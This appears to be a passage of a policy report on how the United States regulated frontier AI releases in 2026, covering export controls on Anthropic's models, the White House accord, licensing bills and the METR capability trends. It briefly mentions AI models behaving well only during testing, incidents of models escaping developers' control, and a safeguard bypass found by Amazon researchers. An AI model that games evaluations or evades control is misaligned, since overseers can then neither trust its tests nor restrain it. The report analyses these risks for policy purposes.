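They also have little basis for judging the testers. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been told to report informally to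 a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear politics will affect its findings.

### Which powers of a licence the government used

In June and July, the government used most of the four powers of a licensing authority, but it backed them with a clear legal order only in Anthropic's case.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
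|---|---|---|
| Forbidding the activity without permission | Yes, for access by foreigners, which in practice stopped all access | No, but OpenAI held back the public launch when asked |
| Attaching conditions | A list of approved users, then commitments covering future models | Government approval of the first customers |
| Inspecting | Government tests before launch and during the dispute, with Anthropic's cooperation | Government tests before the public launch, with OpenAI's cooperation |
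| Withdrawing permission | In effect, three days after release, with a right to reimpose the controls | Not used |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, in a new and disputed reading | None that obliged OpenAI to wait |

In 2026, the United States controlled model releases mostly without the safeguards that companies normally have when they need a licence: criteria they can read, a deadline for the decision, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

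Neither company had any published criteria to meet. The NSA's threshold is classified, and in June it did not yet exist. The executive order limits the government's early access to 30 days but does not require officials to decide by then. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

Anthropic received a general reason, the risk of foreign military use, but not the evidence behind it. There was no public decision in OpenAI's case, and the press learned the reason from an unnamed source.

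A company can also challenge an export order in court, as Anthropic's customer did. A request is harder to challenge because the government can reply that it made no decision, and because the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Lutnick's letter also went through less internal review than an application for an ordinary export licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that a letter like Lutnick's does not need those departments' approval, S&P Global (2026) reports. Lutnick could therefore ban foreign access to Fable worldwide with fewer approvals than BIS might need to let one foreign customer use it.

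Speed alone does not make such an order arbitrary. The Federal Aviation Administration acted just as fast after Boeing's door-plug accident. But each grounded aircraft could fly again once it passed an inspection, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate what it must do to get the order lifted.

### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing

The administration describes its scheme as voluntary and the export controls as a response to a specific danger. Kessler told the committee that Lutnick's letter was based on the government's own risk evaluation. When the controls ended, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

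In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes a good case for acting fast. If officials believe a bypass gives foreigners access to a cyber weapon, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. An attack on a power grid can't be undone, whereas a wrongly suspended model can be restored in two weeks, as Fable was.

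The Center for American Progress calls these controls the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime", imposed without authority from Congress. It worries about favouritism as well as mistakes. A president could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's release while allowing a release by a rival his family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to label a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

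Even so, the think tank concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic similarly says that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The word "voluntary" does not fit Anthropic's case, because the company faced penalties if it let foreigners use its models without a licence. The word is formally correct for OpenAI, but it became less convincing when Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. After that, a developer would have good reason to treat a request as an instruction, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description.

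OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios's source, so fear does not fully explain what it did. Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, and that a say in choosing early customers is valuable. The evidence for political retaliation is weaker. The timing and the earlier quarrel make it reasonable to suspect, but Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, and the government applied similar pressure to OpenAI two weeks later.

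### Whether a certificate would have helped

Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for almost a year and a half when Lutnick's letter arrived. The certificate did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic defended itself with test results and did not mention the certificate in either of its public statements.

A good management system would still have been useful, because such systems exist to handle problems like the one Amazon found. Sacks claimed that Anthropic refused to act, and an auditor with access to the company's records could have checked whether it had followed its own procedure.

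The dispute was about how dangerous the bypass was. Even if an auditor had confirmed that Anthropic applied its own criteria correctly, Lutnick could still have thought them too lenient. To settle the dispute, the two sides needed a test of what Fable could do that weaker models could not, and a limit they had both accepted beforehand.

Anthropic acknowledged after the dispute that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score bypasses on four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the third, because by Anthropic's account it mostly consisted of asking the model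 to read some code and fix the flaws. The June proposal does not specify what total score would justify taking a model away from its users.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It resembles a short management-system standard. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments:

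- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

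The accord is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about which dangers to watch, and it covers training as well as products on sale. Like the ISO standard, it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. It also has no penalties (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

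On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. Each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did, and the auditor will check the company against its own standards.

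If the accord had been in force in June, an auditor might have told Lutnick whether Anthropic's monitoring worked as intended. Lutnick would still have had to decide whether Amazon's finding justified shutting off a model used around the world.

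## Proposals to license frontier AI and the arguments about them

The White House accord does not settle who decides that a model is too dangerous to offer. Under a licensing law, a regulator would decide using written criteria, and the developer would have to wait for its decision. Researchers, senators and AI companies have been drafting such schemes since 2023. Most of the main proposals of 2026 would give the government some power to stop a model, but few would make developers wait for permission.

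### Designs from 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards.

Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. They thought only the riskiest activities justified a licence, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

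In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To keep the licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions are much like those in a management-system standard, except that a company that didn't meet them could not operate.

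The campaign group ControlAI went furthest. Its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* proposed separate licences for operating large data centres, training powerful models, and putting an approved model to new uses. Licensing data centres would make the training licence easier to enforce, because a company that wanted to train in secret would need a data centre operator willing to risk its licence.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, also from 2024, sets out the steps most clearly. It proposes "approval regulation", under which a company may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. The scheme covers only the largest AI projects and requires approval at two main points, before training and before deployment. The steps below show how it might work for a developer that wants to use ten times as much computing power as it did for its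 last model. The order of the steps is Salvador's, and the examples are illustrations.

1. Entry. The regulator decides whether the project is large enough to need approval. A university training a small model never enters the process.
2. Approval to train. The regulator judges the developer's plan, what its previous model could do and whether its security could keep thieves away from the new one. If it refuses, the model never comes into existence.
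3. Scrutiny during training. The regulator keeps watching, so that it can react if the half-trained model turns out to be much better at hacking than anyone predicted.
4. Approval to deploy. The regulator now has a model to experiment on. If the model gives novices useful help with a dangerous virus, the company has to add safeguards and apply again, or keep the model off the market.
5. Monitoring after release. Users may find a way past the safeguards that the experiments missed, and the regulator can then reconsider.

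Salvador names five difficulties: companies may deploy without permission, nobody has specified what makes a model ready, experiments on models are unreliable, safe models need a quick way out of the process, and the paperwork could become excessive. The lack of a specification is probably the worst of these, because without one there is no standard for approving deployment.

### Five proposals from 2026

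The proposals of 2026 are more cautious. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for a federal law. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would place a "duty of care" (a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) on developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, whose terms Reuters summarised from a Politico report in October. The fifth proposal, by Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*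 (2026).

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who evaluates, and who pays | Who may block a model | At what threshold of harm | Consent needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, in three tiers by size | Private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, hired by the developer | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | No |
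| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the department's request | The same figures, if the cause is a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | The government's testing unit, with public funding, plus yearly auditors hired by large developers | Nobody | None | No, but the developer must wait for the evaluation or its deadline |
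| Senate duty-of-care draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Government auditors could test products; payment unsettled | The government, subject to challenge in court | "Catastrophic" risks, not yet defined | No general requirement reported |
| AI Safety Board bill | Frontier developers | The board gets access to new models; no payer reported | No such power reported | None reported | No approval reported, but 45 days' access before release |

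As far as their terms are public, none of the five proposals would create a true licence for frontier models, because none would make it unlawful to release a model before an official has approved it. The FRONTIER Act would license only the evaluators. It would also require large developers to register before developing or operating a frontier model, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to do so, but officials could not reject a complete registration because the model was dangerous.

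Warner's bill may come closest to licensing. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* gives its formal name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would let the board set enforceable technical standards, and a developer that released a model in breach of them would presumably face a penalty even without a formal approval requirement. Warner's earlier proposal, made in July and described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), was weaker. Developers would have had to give the NSA a model's weights 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, but they could have ignored whatever the NSA found.

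Other bills come closer to licensing. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. PYMNTS reports that developers could not deploy a model until it met the testing programme's criteria. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes beyond licensing. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had guidelines in place, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

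OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023. By 2026, the company's blueprint called for government testers to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If the testers missed their deadline because they lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Under the act, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer counts as "large" if it has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending counts as "very large" and must also hire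 a licensed evaluator.

The evaluator has a broader task than the auditors Illinois will require. It judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate for both internal use and public release, and reports to the company and the government at least every six months. Judging adequacy addresses the complaint that a developer can comply with the state laws by following a bad framework.

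But the bill's test of adequacy is loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and a developer that forecast $50 billion in benefits would pass. The developer knows far more about its forecasts than about the odds of disaster. Rejecting the evaluator's advice is also not a listed violation. The developer has to answer within 14 days, and the evaluator then states whether the answer is good enough.

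If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then act in stages:

- A provisional order can restrict development, release or internal use at once. The secretary normally has to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
- The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, has to show the company the information it relied on, and carries the burden of proof.
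- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making new findings. The department must publish it, with redactions.
- The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Ignoring an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The companies in the June dispute had almost none of these protections. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause may be easy to avoid, because a future secretary could again cite the fear of foreign military use, which was the basis for the June export controls.

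*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report involve no injury. One is the theft of a model's weights, and requiring developers to report it closes a gap in the state laws. But the secretary could not restrict a model over a series of small escapes from control unless together they posed an imminent risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

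Another weakness of the act is that officials may raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. A research company with billions from investors but no product would also escape most of the duties, because it has no revenue.

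### Where the bills stand before January 2027

None of these proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the duty-of-care negotiations had stalled. On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected that it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

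*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their House majority is enough to pass a bill there, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump said in September that existing powers were sufficient, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

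Some Republicans are interested. Cruz said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and Hawley supports mandatory testing before release. But Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee chairs would rather keep the subject in their own committees. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that passing legislation will be difficult because AI advances in larger steps than legislation does.

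The most likely sticking point is preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Cruz insists on dealing with what he calls a patchwork. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would both replace some state rules with federal ones, and Democrats have resisted such proposals, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* An early version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations covering transparency, audits and incident reports has no end date. If Congress passed the act and a later administration declined to use the powers it grants, the states could do little to fill the gap.

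### The argument for licensing

To justify making developers wait for permission, a supporter has to establish four things:

- Some of the possible harms are so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
- Developers' own incentives are too weak to prevent those harms.
- A regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one reliably enough.
- The harm prevented is worth more than the costs in delay, lost competition and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

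A critic who defeats any one of these has defeated the case for a licence, though perhaps not the case for weaker rules.

### Harms too large to compensate

Courts usually deal with dangerous products after they cause harm, and a company that expects to pay for that harm has a reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained in a 1984 article why this incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed what the company owns. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million. At that value, a developer worth $500 billion would be bankrupt after 50,000 deaths. An epidemic that killed a million people would cost it no more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the other 950,000 deaths.

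Critics can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it justifies licensing. Chemistry textbooks and ordinary computers could also contribute to a disaster, but nobody needs permission to publish or sell them. The government could instead step in when it sees a danger coming, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, and leave every other release alone.

Warner replies that a disaster may come without warning. If so, an emergency order would come too late to prevent it. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismisses talk of human extinction but worries about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He criticised the Senate's duty-of-care draft for concentrating on reports after an incident, saying "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back".

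Warner's reply is convincing for the small class of harms that are both huge and sudden. It does not justify licensing models whose worst effects are fraud or bad advice, because those harms build up over time and courts can compensate many of the victims.

### Whether developers would be careful anyway

A developer profits from releasing a model early, while people outside the company bear most of the risk. Senator Brian Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves or maximise the value of those listings. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

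On the other side, a company that caused a catastrophe would probably not survive it, and developers have sometimes shown restraint. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for a slower pace of development. Trump was suspicious and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy.

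The call for a slowdown is better evidence for regulation than against it. Any of the four companies could have slowed down by itself that day. Their joint request suggests that each expected to lose ground if it went first, and that disadvantage is the usual reason for a rule that binds everyone. Some of them may also have hoped to shape the rule in their favour.

Weak incentives justify a binding rule, but that rule need not be a licence. ARI's letter, for example, asks Congress for mandatory standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for approval of each model.

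### Whether a regulator can tell safe from unsafe

The case for a licence is weakest on how AI would be assessed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI's blueprint depends on things that do not yet exist: evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself, and a supply of certified assessors. A licensing authority would need all of these too, and mistakes in its tests would matter more because the results would decide whether a product could be sold.

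A fairly good test can still lead to poor decisions when dangerous models are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers submit 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. On average, the regulator would stop 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four in five refusals would be mistakes.

One reply from supporters is that false alarms may be worth accepting. If wrongly refusing a model costs its developer two months of sales and wrongly approving one kills thousands of people, a regulator should accept many false alarms. This is a good reply as long as the test catches most dangerous models. It fails if models learn to behave well during testing, because the test would then miss dangerous models while still raising false alarms.

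The other reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do with manufacturers, and refuse any model whose developer can't make a convincing case. But METR, with access to Anthropic's unpublished material, could not confirm that the company would have noticed a higher risk. If the best-informed outsiders can't be sure, a strict burden of proof would stop nearly every frontier model, and licensing would in effect be a moratorium. Sanders and Casar openly want a pause, but anyone who wants releases to continue has to specify a lower standard of proof.

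Requiring a license before training is even harder to justify, because there is no model to examine yet. Its defenders have to argue either that officials can predict dangerous abilities from a plan, or that officials should check only what they can see in advance, such as security against theft.

OpenAI proposes building the government's testing unit first and making evaluations compulsory once the unit has the staff. That order is sensible, but the Institute for Security and Technology sees a risk if the same bill also overrides state laws. Congress can override them in a single vote, while the testing unit will take years to build, so the state laws could disappear long before anything replaces them.

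### Delay, competition and capture

Delaying a release keeps a better model from patients, programmers, and security teams who could use it to find flaws in their own software. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days in the summer, Warner's bill would give the board 45 days, and Chinese companies commonly wait two to five months. For a developer that releases a model every three months, 45 days is half the time between releases. The developer could begin the 45-day period while still finishing its own tests, though, so the real delay might be shorter.

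A deadline protects developers from a slow regulator. OpenAI's version would let a developer proceed if the regulator missed the deadline. This is a serious drawback, because Congress or a president could then disable the check by underfunding the regulator. The AI testing unit's small budget suggests that this risk is real. A fairer rule might let the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons.

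Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups, called the audits in the Illinois bill an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). But the Illinois duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act requires audits only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, which can afford lawyers. The objection is stronger for companies just below a threshold, which might avoid growing past it or sell themselves to a larger rival that already has a compliance department.

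Licensing is harder to apply to models with open weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a published model, so a regulator would have to test it without them. Some models would fail that test but pass if offered only as an online service. A single standard for all models could therefore amount to a ban on open models at the frontier. Universities and small firms that build on such models would then depend more on a few large companies, and outside researchers would find it harder to study how the models work.

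The FRONTIER Act does not ban publishing a model's weights, but counts it as a substantial modification that needs a new risk assessment. An emergency order would also cover altered versions of a model. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone abroad who had downloaded the weights before the order could therefore keep using them.

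Supporters of licensing say that releasing a model's weights should require permission because nobody can undo the release. Opponents say that Chinese developers publish strong models too, so an American licence would place a considerable burden on American researchers and protect the public only from American weights. The supporters are right about a model with a dangerous ability that no open model yet has, but the opponents are right once an equally capable foreign model is available for download.

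Regulatory capture can come from the industry or from politicians. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Two of the five proposals in the table come from companies they would regulate. Neither company wants officials to approve each release, though that would be the strongest barrier to newcomers. Both want to replace state laws, and Anthropic's draft would also prevent every part of the government except one federal judge from suspending a model. The companies seem to want protection from regulators more than from competitors.

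The risk of political capture is harder to dismiss after June 2026, because a president with the power to refuse licences could use it for the favouritism that the Center for American Progress warned about. Supporters of licensing reply that the government has already restricted models without a licensing law, so the alternative to a licence may be pressure with no rules at all. A statute could limit the grounds for refusal, require published reasons and let a court decide quickly. The supporters' reply is strong only if the statute has those clauses, because approval powers without them would make favouritism easier.

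### What the US Constitution allows

Those clauses also matter in court, because a developer could argue under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, that a model licence is a licence to speak. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the decision has little force as a precedent. In 2001 another appeals court, in a case about software for copying DVDs, agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the law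 was aimed at what the program did.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute a model's weights, because they are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can tell what a model will say about a topic by reading its billions of weights. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment does often protect a model's answers, partly because users have a right to receive information. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

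Whether a licensing requirement survived in court would depend heavily on the grounds for refusing a licence. A requirement based on whether a model can break into computers targets what the model does, and a court would probably uphold it if the government showed that the danger was serious and the rule no broader than necessary. A court would almost certainly strike down a requirement based on a chatbot's opinions, as registration in China partly is. A requirement based on biological weapons risk falls between these cases, because the danger lies in information, some of which is in scientific journals.

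The procedure for restricting a model matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, go to court promptly, and delay a film only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's draft would meet these conditions fairly well, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before a model was suspended. The FRONTIER Act meets them less well. No court could review a provisional order for up to 45 days, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Afterwards, the company would have to show that the secretary had acted unreasonably or unlawfully. If courts decided that models are not speech, the act's procedure would probably be adequate.

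In recent years the US Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. A president who tried to license AI models under an old statute on another subject would therefore have a weak legal case, but Congress could pass a licensing law under its power over interstate commerce.

### Ball's alternative: private regulators and protection from lawsuits

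Some people who accept that frontier AI needs outside checks doubt that a government agency can carry them out. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Under Ball's plan, the government authorises private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them and audits those developers every year. Joining is voluntary, but certified developers are protected from lawsuits over harm other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless or deceitful. A body can withdraw a developer's certificate, which ends the legal protection, and the government can withdraw authorisation from a body that ignores violations.

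Ball's scheme resembles accredited ISO certification but adds a legal reward, so a developer that lost its certificate would lose that reward as well as some contracts. The private bodies could pay salaries that attract specialists and could rewrite their standards faster than an agency could. Because the scheme is voluntary, it raises fewer constitutional problems than a licence.

The main danger is that private bodies would compete for clients by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Ball relies on the government to close lenient bodies. But to notice the leniency, officials would need some of the expertise that they lacked, which was the reason for using private bodies. They might also hesitate to close a body that certified two of the three largest developers.

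The reward, protection from liability, also has a flaw. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so protection from a $10 trillion claim is worth no more to it than protection from one just large enough to bankrupt it. The protection helps the developer most in medium-sized cases, such as a cyberattack that costs a hospital $50 million, where the hospital would lose a claim that the developer could have paid. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection of this kind.

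Parts of the idea have reached Washington anyway. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding mention reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed it with the companies. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested that companies work out rules they could accept and then some kind of certification, possibly similar to international quality-management standards. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the government had reviewed the decision, and a private AI regulator whose certificate was compulsory might face the same limit.

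The FRONTIER Act borrows Ball's idea of authorised private bodies, but it requires the largest developers to use them and gives those developers no protection from lawsuits in return. Instead, it protects the evaluators. Nobody could sue an evaluator over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This may persuade cautious firms to become evaluators despite the risk, but it removes one reason for them to be thorough. An evaluator could still lose its licence, which the government must revoke if models the evaluator approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

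## What differs for frontier AI developers

The laws and bills on frontier AI cover perhaps a dozen companies. These companies have little in common with the bakeries, warehouses and factories that usually hold management-system certificates, so certification that works well for a factory may suit them badly.

### Yearly audits of a fast-changing product

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

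If the trend held, the length of task a model can do would grow about tenfold in the year between two ISO audits (3.3 doublings) and 1,024-fold over the three years of a certificate (ten doublings). A developer whose best model could do a two-hour task when the company was certified would have one that could do a 20-hour task at the audit a year later. By the time the certificate expired, its latest model could do a task of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

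The table gives the same calculation for other intervals, along with a slower rate.

| Interval | Where it applies | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Access before release in Senator Warner's bill | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Reports on internal use in New York and Illinois | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | Evaluators' reports under the FRONTIER Act | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
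| 1 year | ISO surveillance visits and the Illinois audit | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 3 years | An ISO certificate | 1,000 times | 48 times |

The slower rate is METR's (2026) average for its whole record, calculated in January. METR found a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023. Since the rate has changed before, the latest one may not last three years.

Small errors in the growth rate also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the tenfold yearly growth somewhere between eight and thirteen times, and the thousandfold figure between about 550 and 2,200. The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth, as ErnestScribbler found that they could be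 off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Work inside the companies is also messier than METR's tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's own agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

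Even so, OpenAI's figures show quick progress. Its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are twice as long, in October.

The calculation is best read as a rough guide to how quickly an auditor's evidence goes out of date. A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and a model can improve greatly at both without getting better at growing viruses. Models also remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

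Even at the slower rate, last year's audit is a poor guide to this year's model. This is a reason to prefer rules that apply whenever a new model appears, such as California's public report or a licence for each model. Rapid change is less of a problem for the content of a management-system standard, because a requirement to set a threshold and test against it will still make sense in three years, even though a particular set of test questions may be useless in three months.

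### Counting operations

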